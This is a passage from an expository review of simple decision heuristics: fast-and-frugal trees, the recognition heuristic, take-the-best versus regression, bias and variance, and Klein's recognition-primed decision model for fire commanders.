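The tree ignores most of the measurements that hospitals take, and it puts a patient of 63 in the same age group as one of 90. According to Todd and Gigerenzer, it still classified patients more accurately than some complex statistical methods. This shows that a short list of questions can produce accurate classifications, but not that doctors think this way. A person can apply the tree in seconds, but finding the right questions and cut-off points may take a lot of computing.

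Lee Green and David Mehr's 1997 tree is for deciding whether to send a patient to the coronary care unit or a regular nursing bed. If an electrocardiogram shows a change in the ST segment, the patient goes to the unit. If it doesn't, and chest pain is not the main complaint, the patient gets a regular bed. If chest pain is the main complaint, a patient with at least one of five other risk factors goes to the unit, and a patient with none gets a regular bed.

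In both of these trees, the first question can send a patient straight to the high-risk group and the second can send one straight to the low-risk group. Other arrangements are possible, and the choice determines which mistakes the tree will make. Suppose that each of three signs appears, independently, in 80 percent of high-risk patients and 20 percent of the others. The same three questions in the same order can then give very different results, depending on the arrangement.

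| Early exits at questions 1 and 2 | Patients classed as high risk | High-risk patients found | Others wrongly classed as high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | those with any of the signs | 99% | 49% |
| high, low | those with sign 1, or with both 2 and 3 | 93% | 23% |
| low, high | those with sign 1 and either 2 or 3 | 77% | 7% |
| low, low | those with all three signs | 51% | 1% |

A hospital that considers a missed heart attack much worse than an unnecessary stay in the unit should choose one of the arrangements near the top. A hospital with few beds may have to accept more misses.

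Researchers have also designed a tree to help soldiers at checkpoints in Afghanistan judge whether an approaching car carried civilians or a suicide bomber. Others have used trees to describe decisions that people already make, such as British judges' decisions on bail.

### The gaze heuristic

Calculating where a ball will land is hard because its path depends on speed, angle, air resistance, wind and spin. A player who uses the gaze heuristic ignores all of these and doesn't calculate the landing point. Once the ball is high in the air, the player looks at it, starts running, and adjusts the running speed so that the angle of gaze stays the same. This leads the player to where the ball comes down.

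The rule fails if the ball has only just been hit, because it is still rising. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe a version for this case, in which the player runs so that the image of the ball rises at a constant rate. Simple mechanics explains why it works. Suppose that there is no air resistance, that the flight lasts T seconds and that the ball moves horizontally at speed v. With g for gravity, after t seconds

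height of the ball = ½ × g × t × (T − t)

horizontal distance from the landing point = v × (T − t)

For someone standing at the landing point, how high the ball appears depends on the height divided by the distance:

height ÷ distance = g × t ÷ 2v

If a fly ball will land where the player is standing, the tangent of the player's angle of gaze grows in proportion to time, so the ball seems to climb steadily. If it climbs faster and faster, it will land behind the player, who should run back. If its climb slows down, it will land in front, and the player should run forward. The player doesn't need to know the strength of gravity, the ball's speed or its flight time.

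Experiments have found that ball players rely on rules like the gaze heuristic, which is to run so that the angle of their gaze to the ball stays constant. Dogs chasing a Frisbee, and bats, birds and dragonflies chasing prey, also keep a constant angle to the target. The evidence that people use the gaze heuristic is good, but catching a ball differs from most judgements. A player can see at every moment whether the angle is changing and correct for it, whereas a person guessing the size of a city gets no such feedback.

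### The recognition heuristic

A person who has heard of only one of two cities can guess that it is the larger. Goldstein and Gigerenzer, in *Models of Ecological Rationality*, define this recognition heuristic as inferring that the recognised object has the higher value on the criterion. They asked about a dozen Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio is larger. About two thirds of the Americans correctly chose San Diego, as did all the Germans. Every German had heard of San Diego, but about half had never heard of San Antonio. The Americans had heard of both cities, so they could not use the heuristic. The example is only suggestive, because the groups were tiny and the Germans who recognised both cities also answered correctly.

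Not recognising a name can be informative because the world influences which names people come across. Few people know how large a university's endowment is, for example, but newspapers may mention rich universities more often, so people are more likely to have heard of them. The rule also relies on a very good memory for what people have come across before. In an experiment by Lionel Standing, people saw 10,000 pictures for five seconds each. Two days later, they saw pairs of one old and one new picture and identified the old one in 8,300 of 10,000 pairs. Allowing for lucky guesses, they remembered about 6,600 pictures.

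Recognition here means only having come across something before. It differs from availability, which depends on recall, and from an expert's recognition of a familiar type of situation.

How useful the rule is depends on the recognition validity, α. Among pairs in which a person recognises only one object, this is the share in which the recognised object has the higher value. Gigerenzer and Goldstein estimated it by asking 26 University of Chicago students which of the 83 German cities they had heard of. The recognised city was larger in about 80 percent of the possible comparisons.

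Goldstein and Gigerenzer used this number to work out how well someone who follows the rule will do overall. Suppose there are N objects and the person recognises n of them. If the person recognises one object in a pair, the answer is right with probability α. If the person recognises neither, it is a guess and right half of the time. If the person recognises both, the answer depends on other knowledge and is right with probability β, the knowledge validity. The share of correct answers over all pairs is

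2 × (n/N) × ((N − n)/(N − 1)) × α + ((N − n)/N) × ((N − n − 1)/(N − 1)) × ½ + (n/N) × ((n − 1)/(N − 1)) × β

With 100 objects there are 4,950 pairs. Suppose that α is 0.8 and β is 0.6.

| Objects recognised | Pairs with one recognised | Pairs with neither recognised | Pairs with both recognised | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4,950 | 0 | 50.0% |
| 20 | 1,600 | 3,160 | 190 | 60.1% |
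| 50 | 2,500 | 1,225 | 1,225 | 67.6% |
| 60 | 2,400 | 780 | 1,770 | 68.1% |
| 80 | 1,600 | 190 | 3,160 | 66.1% |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 4,950 | 60.0% |

A person who recognises 50 of the 100 objects gets about 68 percent of the answers right. One who recognises all 100 gets 60 percent, the same as one who recognises only 20. Goldstein and Gigerenzer call this a less-is-more effect. It occurs because a person who recognises every object cannot use recognition to choose between them and must rely on other knowledge, which is less accurate.

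The effect requires α to be greater than β, and the calculation assumes that neither changes as the person learns more names. But people who learn the names of more cities usually learn other things about them too. If β rose to 0.7 by the time the person recognised all 100, they would get 70 percent right and the effect would disappear.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein (2011), in *The recognition heuristic*, recount that their group discovered the effect by accident. Hoffrage needed a hard and an easy set of questions for an experiment with German students, so he chose American cities for the hard set and German cities for the easy one. The students scored slightly higher on the American cities. His questions were a representative sample of each country's cities, so this is better evidence than a surprising result for a single pair of cities.

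The effect has also appeared with single questions. In earlier research by Goldstein, about 60 percent of American students knew that Detroit was larger than Milwaukee, compared with 90 percent of a similar group of Germans. When the BBC asked radio listeners the same question in 2009, 65 percent in New York and 82 percent in London answered correctly, though this was not a controlled experiment.

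In another study, Peter Ayton and Dilek Önkal asked 50 Turkish and 54 British students to forecast 32 English football matches. The Turkish students knew very little about the teams but were almost as accurate as the British, getting 63 percent right compared with 66 percent. When a Turkish student was completely unfamiliar with one team and at least somewhat familiar with the other, the student chose the familiar team in 627 of 662 cases.

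### Do people follow these rules?

Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) measured how accurate take-the-best was by simulating people who followed it perfectly. They assumed that real people use the rule, which is hard to test because different rules often lead to the same choice. Someone who says that Munich is larger than Mainz could be using take-the-best, tallying, or neither. Researchers therefore need cases where the rules disagree, such as Karlsruhe and Wuppertal, or must observe which cues people look up and how long they take.

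Ben Newell, Nicola Weston and David Shanks examined each step of take-the-best separately. In their first experiment, people followed the search rule in 75 percent of cases, the stopping rule in 80 percent and the decision rule in 89 percent. In the second, the figures were 92, 89 and 89 percent. But only a third of the participants followed take-the-best at least 90 percent of the time, the researchers' standard for counting someone as a user of it.

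Gigerenzer and Brighton reasonably consider the 90 percent standard unrealistically high. A person who uses take-the-best but makes a mistake in one case out of ten will often fall just short of 90 percent by chance. But the averages are not strong evidence for take-the-best, because people who weigh up all the cues will also make most of the choices it predicts. The figures for the stopping rule are more informative, because stopping at the first useful cue is the main difference between take-the-best and weighing up all the cues. In the first experiment, people broke this rule in one case out of five.

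In another study, by Newell and Shanks, only 3 of 16 participants looked up the cues in order of validity. The validities were 0.80, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.69, and participants had 60 practice trials to learn them. Gigerenzer and Brighton replied that 60 trials were too few, because even a person with a perfect memory would need at least 100 to notice that a cue with a validity of 0.70 is better than one with 0.69.

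Chance makes the order even harder to learn. Over 60 trials, the success rate of a cue with a validity of 0.75 typically varies by 5 or 6 percentage points, which is at least as much as the gap between neighbouring cues. Someone who kept a perfect record would still often get the order wrong. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether people try to search by validity. But if the order is this hard to learn in a laboratory with immediate feedback, people who use take-the-best outside the laboratory must often use it with the wrong order.

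The strongest support for take-the-best comes from Bryan Bergert and Robert Nosofsky, who compared it with a model that weighs and adds all the cues. They allowed for some randomness in people's choices and tested both models on each participant separately. They concluded that the "vast majority of subjects" had adopted take-the-best. In a further study, they measured response times. People who use take-the-best should answer quickly when the most important cue settles the choice and more slowly when they have to go further down the list. Most participants' times fitted this pattern. Nosofsky was not an obvious supporter of simple heuristics, as he had long promoted a rival theory that people judge a case by comparing it with examples they remember.

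Evidence from other kinds of tasks is also mixed and depends on the task. A 1989 review by Kevin Ford and colleagues covered studies that traced how people gathered information before choosing, for example, an apartment or a job. It found clear evidence that people used noncompensatory rules, and that they weighed and added everything only when there were few options and few features. The psychologist Roger Shepard had earlier reported that teachers and doctors often claim to use about seven criteria, although tests showed that they often used only one. Gigerenzer and Goldstein suggest that both the claims and the test results may be right, because someone who uses take-the-best may draw on many cues over time but decide each case by one. Other researchers have found that take-the-best describes the decisions of airport customs officers and professional burglars well.

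People's choices have matched the recognition heuristic more closely. In Goldstein and Gigerenzer's experiments, the rule predicted about 90 to 100 percent of individual participants' choices, even when the experimenters had taught them facts that pointed the other way. Rüdiger Pohl tested whether people use the rule more when it works better. Among Swiss cities, recognition is a good guide to population, with a validity of 0.86, but almost useless for judging distance from Interlaken, with a validity of 0.51. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that 89 percent of Pohl's participants relied on recognition to judge population and 54 percent did so to judge distance. So people rely on recognition less when it is a poor guide, but many still seem to use it.

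Tobias Richter and Pamela Späth tested whether other knowledge can override recognition. They taught German participants which of several familiar American cities had an international airport, and told them that large cities usually have one. On average, people judged the familiar city to be larger than an unfamiliar one 98 percent of the time when they knew it had an airport, 95 percent when they didn't know whether it did, and 82 percent when they knew it had none. Richter and Späth concluded that people combine recognition with other knowledge.

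However, averages can hide differences between people. Gigerenzer and Brighton looked at individual participants and found that most, though not all, almost always chose the city they recognised, even when it had no airport. Nine did so in all 32 choices, and eight more in 31. The experiment therefore suggests that some people rely on recognition alone and others combine it with other knowledge.

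Even perfect agreement with the rule doesn't prove that a person uses it. Suppose people see 100 pairs with one familiar city, which is the larger city in 80 of them. A person who uses only recognition will choose the familiar city in all 100. Another person, who also considers other facts, might choose it in 76 of those 80 pairs and in 10 of the other 20. That person would agree with the rule 86 percent of the time without following it. Researchers can detect the difference by comparing choices when the familiar city is larger with choices when it is smaller. Someone who uses only recognition can't tell these cases apart, so they will choose the familiar city equally often in both.

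Hilbig, Erdfelder and Pohl built a model to measure how often people actually use the recognition heuristic. In the task, people first judge which of two cities is larger, then say which names they recognise. One such data set used 17 large cities from around the world, including Shanghai and Montreal. Most early studies reported only how often people's choices agreed with the heuristic, so they probably overestimated how many people relied on recognition alone.

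### How does a person choose a rule?

If people have a toolbox of heuristics, a theory of judgement must also predict which one they will use. Otherwise, it is open to the complaint Gigerenzer made about representativeness and availability. His own rules are much more precise, but their predictions are still vague if the theory doesn't specify which rule applies.

Which heuristic people use depends partly on what they remember. Gigerenzer and Brighton give the example of a visitor to Wimbledon in 2003 who has to bet on a match between Andy Roddick and Tommy Robredo. A visitor who has heard only of Roddick can use the recognition heuristic. One who has heard of both players but knows nothing else about them can't, but may use the fluency heuristic, which means betting on the player whose name comes to mind faster. Only a visitor who knows facts such as the players' rankings can use take-the-best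 or tallying. Julian Marewski and Lael Schooler turned this idea into a computer model of memory. The model makes clear predictions about people who know little, but allows several rules for those who know more.

People can also learn from results which rule to use. In a theory by Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto, success makes a person more likely to use the same rule again. In a simple version, each rule has a score, each success adds a point, and the chance of using a rule is its share of the total points. Suppose take-the-best and tallying both start with 10 points, and a person uses each 15 times. If take-the-best succeeds 12 times and tallying 8 times, the scores are 22 and 18, and the chance of using take-the-best next time is 22 out of 40, or 55 percent. The theory therefore predicts a gradual shift, which experiments can test. Rieskamp and Otto, and Arndt Bröder in separate research,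 found that people move towards take-the-best in settings where some cues matter much more than others.

Learning of this kind needs feedback, which people often don't get. But Anja Dieckmann and Rieskamp found that people tended to prefer take-the-best after observing that the cues overlapped a lot, without being told whether their answers were right. This is a sensible choice, because looking at more cues adds little when they overlap. The finding also suggests that choosing a rule doesn't always take more effort than the rule saves.

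A person who is able to use the recognition heuristic must still judge whether it suits the question. In their 2011 review, Gigerenzer and Goldstein expect people to use it when recognition is a good guide to the criterion, when the information comes from memory rather than a table, and when people know the names from ordinary life rather than the experiment. People may also drop the rule if they suspect a trick. When Gigerenzer and Goldstein asked audiences abroad to choose between Detroit and Milwaukee, some people who had never heard of Milwaukee chose it because they thought the question must have a surprising answer.

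These conditions are reasonable, and the authors did not invent them to explain away bad results, because they had already assumed them in their original work. But it is hard to observe whether someone suspects a trick. If researchers raise that possibility only after people have failed to follow the rule, no experiment can count against the theory. Researchers can avoid this by deciding beforehand in which settings they expect people to use the rule, as Pohl's comparison of population and distance made possible.

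Some psychologists suggest that people have a single procedure instead of separate tools. On this account, people collect evidence until one option is far enough ahead, and only the required lead varies. When comparing Karlsruhe and Wuppertal, a person who requires a small lead stops at the football team and chooses Karlsruhe, as take-the-best does. Someone who requires a larger lead keeps looking. If each cue is weighted by its validity, Karlsruhe's lead falls from 0.87 to 0.12 after the licence plate, and the industrial belt then puts Wuppertal ahead. This account also predicts that people will sometimes look at one cue and sometimes at many, so such variation does not by itself show that they switch between rules.

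Gigerenzer and Brighton ask researchers to test several models against one another on each participant's choices, instead of only checking whether one rule fits. Critics of the recognition heuristic have not always done this. Many concluded, without specifying a model, that people combine recognition with other knowledge. When Marewski and colleagues formulated such models, none explained the data better than recognition alone. But Gigerenzer and Goldstein acknowledged in 2011 that little was known about why some people stop relying on recognition when other facts contradict it, or about which strategies they use instead.

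## When does a simple rule predict better than a complex model?

A computer can follow take-the-best or tallying exactly, so researchers can measure how accurate these rules are without knowing whether people use them. In comparisons with standard statistical methods on real data, such as city populations and house prices, the simple rules have often predicted better. The reasons are statistical, and they also help to explain when the simple rules predict worse.

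### Fitting and predicting

A method that closely fits the cases used to adjust it may still predict new cases poorly. Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate this with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They drew random samples of 30 days and fitted polynomial curves of different degrees to them. The higher the degree, the more times a curve can bend, and the closer it came to the 30 temperatures in the sample. But when they used the curves to predict other days, the error fell only up to degree 4 and then rose.

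A curve with few bends can follow how temperature changes with the seasons, while one with many bends can also fit a single cold day in May, which doesn't help predict the rest of the month. When a method picks up chance features of a sample and predicts worse as a result, statisticians call it overfitting.

Researchers usually detect overfitting by cross-validation. They split the data at random, fit the method to one part and test it on the other, then average the results over many such splits. Many have skipped this test. Seth Roberts and Harold Pashler estimated in 2000 that, in psychology alone, thousands of articles offered a good fit as their only evidence for a model.

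### Bias, variance and noise

The average squared error of a method's predictions has three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias has its statistical meaning here. Variance measures how widely the predictions from individual samples scatter around their average. Noise is random variation in the outcomes, which no method can predict.

In the restaurant example, the choice was between the plain average of the reviews and an estimate halfway between that average and the town's typical rating. Suppose the restaurant is really 0.6 stars better than typical and single reviews have a standard deviation of 1 star. The plain average of n reviews has no bias and a variance of 1/n. The halfway estimate is 0.3 stars too low on average, so its squared bias is 0.09, but its variance is a quarter as large. The noise is the same for both, so the table leaves it out.

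| Reviews | Plain average: bias² + variance | Halfway estimate: bias² + variance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 + 0.200 = 0.200 | 0.090 + 0.050 = 0.140 |
| 8 | 0 + 0.125 = 0.125 | 0.090 + 0.031 = 0.121 |
| 9 | 0 + 0.111 = 0.111 | 0.090 + 0.028 = 0.118 |
| 100 | 0 + 0.010 = 0.010 | 0.090 + 0.003 = 0.093 |

The halfway estimate is better with up to eight reviews and worse with more. Extra reviews reduce the variance of both methods but don't reduce the bias.

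In a second example, Gigerenzer and Brighton made up a temperature pattern that followed a polynomial of degree 3 and drew 30 noisy readings from it. Polynomials of degree 2 are biased because they can't take the true shape, while those of degree 10 are unbiased. But the degree-2 curves predicted better, because the degree-10 curves varied so much from one sample to the next.

### Contests with regression and machine learning

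Linear regression is the standard way to combine cues. It multiplies each cue by a weight and adds up the results, choosing the weights that minimize the squared errors on the data at hand. In the 1970s Robyn Dawes and others found that giving every cue the same weight predicted almost as accurately as regression, and sometimes more accurately. Distinguished listeners at conferences told Dawes this was "impossible", and a journal at first rejected his article with Bernard Corrigan as "premature".

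These early tests were slightly unequal because they checked regression, but not equal weighting, on new cases. In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein cross-validated both on 20 data sets, ten of them from a textbook on regression. Each task was to say which of two things ranks higher, such as which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate. Regression fitted the data better than equal weighting but predicted less accurately on average. Take-the-best predicted better than either, using less than a third as many cues. When Gigerenzer's group asked audiences to guess the result, experienced decision theorists consistently expected take-the-best to be 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate than regression.

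The researchers had simplified the data by turning each measurement into a yes or no, such as whether a house has more living space than the median house. This removed detail that regression could have used. However, take-the-best still did very well in a later test with the exact values, even with tiny training samples.

In 2003, Nick Chater and colleagues gave take-the-best a harder test, again using the populations of German cities. Its rivals were a neural network, two methods that compare a new case with stored ones, and a program that builds decision trees. Take-the-best matched or beat all of them when the methods had learned from up to 40 percent of the cities, but lost when they had learned from more.

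Henry Brighton then found that Chater and colleagues had adjusted the methods to a sample of cities but tested them on all the cities, including that sample. This rewards overfitting, and does so more as the sample grows. Suppose a flexible method gets 95 percent right among cases it has learned from and 70 percent among new ones, while a simple rule gets 78 and 75 percent. If both learn from 50 cases and are tested on those 50 plus 50 new ones, the flexible method scores 82.5 percent and the simple rule 76.5 percent, even though the simple rule predicts new cases better.

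| Cases learned from | Flexible method, all 100 cases | Simple rule, all 100 cases | Flexible method, new cases | Simple rule, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75.0% | 75.6% | 70% | 75% |
| 40 | 80.0% | 76.2% | 70% | 75% |
| 80 | 90.0% | 77.4% | 70% | 75% |

The simple rule always predicts new cases better, but testing on all 100 cases makes the flexible method look better once the sample is fairly large. When Brighton repeated the contest with cross-validation, take-the-best beat every rival at every sample size. He also tried 20 data sets and usually found the same result. Brighton works with Gigerenzer, but cross-validation is standard practice in machine learning, and the correction is sound.

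Simple rules have also done well with business data. Managers often count customers as inactive if they have bought nothing for some time, such as nine months. Wübben and Wangenheim compared this rule with a complex statistical model of buying behaviour. The rule classified 83 percent of customers correctly in an apparel business, compared with 75 percent for the model. At an airline, the rule classified 77 percent correctly and the model 74 percent. In a music business, both classified 77 percent correctly.

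In another study, Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared 14 methods of choosing an investment portfolio with dividing the money equally among the funds, on seven investment problems. The methods used ten years of past returns to choose a portfolio for the next month. Equal division came first of the 15 on one measure of return adjusted for risk and fifth on another, and no method consistently earned more. One reason may be that the other methods need many estimates. With ten funds, a standard method has to estimate 65 numbers (10 average returns, 10 variances and 45 covariances) from 120 months of data, while equal division needs no estimates.

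### Why it can help to ignore how cues are related

The complex methods can reproduce any set of choices that take-the-best makes, so take-the-best has no advantage in bias. If it predicts better, it must have lower variance. To find the source of the difference, Gigerenzer and Brighton compared take-the-best with a "greedy" version. Take-the-best ranks each cue by its validity over all pairs. The greedy version picks the most valid cue first, then repeatedly picks the cue that is most valid in the pairs still undecided, so it takes into account how the cues are related.

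The greedy version of take-the-best fits data better than the original, but it was worse at predicting the populations of German cities, about as bad as the complex methods. One reason is that it has less evidence for judging later cues. Suppose someone knows 10 cities, which make 45 pairs, and each cue separates 30 percent of the pairs, independently of the others. Take-the-best judges the fourth cue on all the pairs it separates, about 14. The greedy version uses only the pairs that the first three cues left undecided, about 15, and the fourth cue separates about 5 of those.

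In two artificial environments, however, each version won once. The cues in the first environment were unrelated, and each was much more informative than the next. For example, eight towns could have sizes 1 to 8, made up of a basic size of 1, plus 4 for feature A, 2 for feature B and 1 for feature C. For each feature, 16 of the 28 possible pairs consist of one town that has it and one that doesn't.

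| Cue | Correct among all pairs it separates | Correct among the pairs that A leaves undecided |
|---|---|---|
| A | 16 of 16 | – |
| B | 12 of 16 | 8 of 8 |
| C | 10 of 16 | 6 of 8 |

Using the cues in the order A, B, C always gives the right answer. But B is only slightly better than C over all pairs, so take-the-best can easily put them in the wrong order after a small sample. The greedy version compares them on pairs where B never errs, so B can't look worse than C. Take-the-best lost in this environment, although mathematicians had proved that it suits environments of this kind. The proofs are about how well the rule fits when its cue order is right, but someone with a small sample must still find that order.

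The second environment was based on the Guttman scale, in which features accumulate. For example, the smallest of four towns has no features, the next has A, the third has A and B, and the largest has A, B and C. Each feature is a cue that is always right when it separates two towns. If the sample contains only the smallest and largest towns, all three cues separate them correctly, and take-the-best keeps all three. The greedy version puts one cue first, say A, which leaves no undecided pair on which to assess the others. It therefore has no evidence about B when it must compare the two middle towns, which only B separates. Take-the-best has that evidence, and it predicted better in this environment.

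Gigerenzer and Brighton found that variance explained almost all of the difference in prediction error in both environments. Ignoring the relations between cues therefore often works in real data, but it can fail even when the rule has no bias.

### Which conditions favour which rule?

Researchers have identified several conditions under which a simple rule should do well.

| Rule | Condition | Result | Found by |
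|---|---|---|---|
| Tallying | The cues explain at most half of the variation in the criterion, there are no more than 10 cases per cue, and the cues are correlated | Often matches or beats regression | Einhorn and Hogarth |
| Take-the-best | Regression ranks the cues in the same order, and no cue has a smaller weight than all later cues together | Makes the same choices as a weighted sum | Martignon and Hoffrage |
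| Take-the-best | The cues are independent once one knows which option is larger, and each has greater odds of being right than all later cues combined | No other rule is better | Katsikopoulos and Martignon |
| Take-the-best | The cues are highly correlated | At least matches a rule that waits for two cues to agree | Dieckmann and Rieskamp |

With few cases per cue, regression has too little data to estimate its weights well, and when the criterion is hard to predict, each case provides less evidence. Correlated cues help both simple rules, because if two cues usually agree, a person loses little by stopping at the first or by weighting them equally. Regression has to split the weight between them, and in a small sample the split depends largely on chance.

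The third condition, sometimes called dominance, is a precise version of the idea that one cue outweighs the rest. If v₁ is the validity of the best cue, v₂ that of the next, and so on, it requires

v₁/(1 − v₁) > [v₂/(1 − v₂)] × [v₃/(1 − v₃)] × …

and the same for each later cue. Validities of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.65 satisfy it, because the odds are 19 for the first cue and 4 × 1.9, or about 7, for the other two together. So the first cue should decide even if both of the others point the other way.

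The German cities do not meet this condition. Having a football team in the top league has a validity of 0.87, or odds of 6.7 to 1. The next two cues, being on the Intercity line and being a state capital, have odds of 3.5 and 3.3. If the cues were independent, the odds for these two would multiply to about 12, enough to outweigh the football team. Take-the-best still predicted the cities' populations better than its rivals, so dominance can't be the reason. Low variance is a better explanation, since there were only 83 cities.

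### What happens with more data?

As the sample grows, variance falls and bias matters more, so more complex methods should catch up with simple ones. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, showed this with one of Czerlinski's 20 data sets, which contains the sale prices of 22 houses and 10 cues such as age and number of bedrooms. The houses make 231 pairs. Take-the-best predicted the remaining pairs better than regression after learning from 20 pairs, but regression was better after 100.

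This test was easier for regression than a test on new houses would have been, because each house in the new test pairs had already appeared in about nine of the 100 pairs used for learning. That may partly explain why Brighton found no such reversal with the German cities.

Other tests also suggest that the advantage of simple rules shrinks with more data. *Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic* (2019) compares a version of take-the-best that gives probabilities with logistic regression, which predicts yes-or-no outcomes, on four data sets. The heuristic was more accurate on homelessness, professors' salaries and city populations. On the fuel consumption of cars, which had many more cases, regression was more accurate at every sample size except the smallest. In a comparison on 63 data sets, researchers found that a few cases are enough to learn a useful simple rule, and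 that tallying was the most robust of the simple rules when samples were small.

But simple rules still work well for some practical computing tasks. In *Applications of Psychological Science for Actionable Analytics*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2018) used fast-and-frugal trees to predict which parts of a program contain defects. The trees had five lines or fewer and outperformed the leading methods from an earlier comparison. They beat standard methods by a large margin when the researchers used only features that developers often change.

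### Is it better to ignore information or to give it less weight?

Parpart and colleagues accept that simple rules can beat ordinary regression, but dispute that ignoring information is what makes them accurate. Their argument starts from ridge regression, which chooses the weights that minimise

squared errors on the data + θ × sum of the squared weights

When θ = 0, this is ordinary regression. A larger θ keeps the weights closer to zero and makes them less sensitive to chance features of the sample. In Bayesian terms, the second part corresponds to a prior belief (one held before seeing the data) that the weights are small, and θ measures how strong that belief is.

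Parpart and colleagues added the assumption that one knows the direction of every cue, for example that more bedrooms raise a house's price. They then strengthened the prior, so that the data counted for less. All the weights shrink towards zero as the prior gets stronger, but they also become equal to one another, because the prior is the same for every cue. Only the relative sizes of the weights matter when comparing two houses, and equal weights give the same choices as counting the cues that favour each house. With an infinitely strong prior, the method therefore becomes tallying.

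Take-the-best comes from a different prior, which shrinks only the part of the model that represents relations between cues. When this prior is infinitely strong, each cue's weight depends only on its validity v and equals 2v − 1. A cue with a validity of 0.87 gets a weight of 0.74, and a cue no better than guessing gets a weight of zero. Take-the-best is then the same as choosing the option favoured by the strongest cue that separates the options.

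Ordinary regression and a heuristic are therefore opposite ends of a scale, and the methods in between use all the information but give some of it less weight. Parpart and colleagues tested many methods along this scale on the 20 data sets, with samples of 10, 20 and (data permitting) 115 pairs. For both priors, an intermediate method was the most accurate in every data set. They conclude that ignoring information is rarely, if ever, the best choice.

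Their results also help explain why tallying did better than regression in earlier comparisons. In those comparisons, the methods had to learn the directions of the cues from the sample, and regression sometimes got them wrong. When the directions were known in advance, the regression end of the scale predicted better than tallying. So part of tallying's earlier advantage came from a difficulty that people often don't have, since most people know that larger houses tend to cost more.

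Parpart and colleagues reported the accuracy for each strength of prior, but someone making predictions has to choose a strength beforehand, and a poor choice could lose some or all of the advantage. Their mathematical claim that more information always helps also assumes that the prior and the model are correct, which nobody can guarantee in what Savage would have called a large world. Still, their experiments are good evidence against the strong claim that discarding information in itself improves predictions. Gigerenzer and Brighton had themselves cited ridge regression, which discards no information, as a method that predicts better by accepting some bias. The evidence for simple rules supports the weaker claim that they often beat flexible methods that have no prior, which is still useful to people who can't work out the best weights.

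Heuristics can also serve as the prior in a regression. *Robust priors for regularized regression* (2020) describes a method that first fits tallying or take-the-best to the data and then pulls the regression weights towards the heuristic's solution instead of towards zero. With a weak pull the method is close to ordinary regression, and with a strong one it matches the heuristic.

### Work from 2026

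*The ABC of heuristics* (2026) tries to unite heuristics with Bayesian reasoning. It uses approximate Bayesian computation, which simulates many possible explanations and keeps those whose results resemble the data in a few simple respects. Participants watched when the parts of a system became active and inferred which parts affected which. A model that relied on simple counts matched their judgements at least as well as full Bayesian models and earlier heuristics did. This is evidence about how people reason, but it doesn't show how accurate the simple counts are.

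Bogdan (2026), in *Free Energy Heuristics*, argues that stopping early can be the best policy for a reasoner who doesn't know how reliable its own evidence is, even if it has unlimited computing power. Each further cue provides information about the question, but it also changes the reasoner's opinion of its own reliability, and in the theory that change carries a penalty. If the reasoner is uncertain enough, the penalty for another cue eventually exceeds the benefit, and it does best to stop.

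The conclusion depends on counting this change of opinion against a policy. Bogdan acknowledges that the result would disappear if one judged policies by their expected benefit, as usual, so the theorem does not show that stopping early makes predictions more accurate. The proof that the policy makes exactly the same choices as take-the-best requires the dominance condition on cue validities that Katsikopoulos and Martignon published in 2006. That condition does not involve the reasoner's uncertainty about its own reliability.

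Bogdan also tested the theory on seven language models from 2025 or earlier. The models answered 45 questions under five instructions, ranging from answering directly to reasoning in about fifteen steps or at any length. On the 31 questions that Bogdan had selected as having no determinable answer, the models were correct 77 percent of the time when they answered directly and 62 percent when they could reason at any length. On the other 14, which had definite answers, accuracy hardly changed. Bogdan had registered the hypothesis in advance, and the statistical result is clear, though the effect was absent or reversed in the two weakest models.

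But the only answer counted as correct on the 31 questions was "cannot be determined". Most of the questions were forecasts, such as whether a certain share of African trade will be within Africa by 2030, and a model that gave a well-founded "yes" or "no" was marked wrong. So the experiment shows that instructions to reason made most of these models choose "cannot be determined" less often. Comparing the accuracy of short and long chains of reasoning would require questions whose answers people can later check, like those about the cities and the houses.

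## When can an expert's intuition be trusted?

Unlike someone who uses take-the-best, experienced firefighters, nurses and chess players often can't say which cue settled their choice, because the answer comes to mind without any sense of how they reached it. The psychologist Gary Klein helped found naturalistic decision making, a field that studies such intuitive judgements where people make them, at fires and on hospital wards. Its researchers tend to admire experts, whereas those who follow Kahneman and Tversky have mostly studied cases in which confident professionals were wrong.

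### Fire commanders

Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 fire officers with an average of 23 years' experience about 32 difficult incidents. They divided the incidents into 156 decision points, where the officer could have done something else. At 127 of these points, the officers had recognised a familiar kind of situation and known what to do. They had needed to invent a solution at another 11, and had deliberately compared options at only 18, although the researchers had expected to hear about hard choices between options. The officers estimated that they made 132 of the 156 decisions in less than a minute.

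Klein and colleagues summed this up as the recognition-primed decision model:

1. The commander recognises the situation as typical of a kind, from cues such as the colour of the smoke.
2. This brings to mind what should happen next and what one normally does.
3. The commander imagines carrying out that action in this particular place.
4. If it would work, the commander does it. If it has a flaw, the commander tries to fix it, and if that fails, moves on to the next most typical action and imagines that.

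In one case, a woman had jumped off a highway overpass and was hanging face down on the supports of a road sign. The commander first thought of the usual rescue harness, but it fastens from the front, and he realised that turning her over would endanger both her and the crew. He rejected a second standard device for the same reason. Then he thought of the belts that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fasten easily from behind, and ordered one. This took him less than a minute. But the belt was made to fit over a firefighter's thick coat, and the woman slipped through it. Luckily, a crew on a ladder below caught her. The commander realised afterwards that a simple rope would have been better. Like Simon's satisficing, the procedure stops at the first option that seems good enough.

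In another case, an officer led a crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the source of the fire. The water had little effect, and the house became very hot and quiet. The officer did not know why, but ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The source was in the basement. The officer attributed the decision to a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues thought the heat, the quiet and the water's small effect did not match the pattern of earlier fires.

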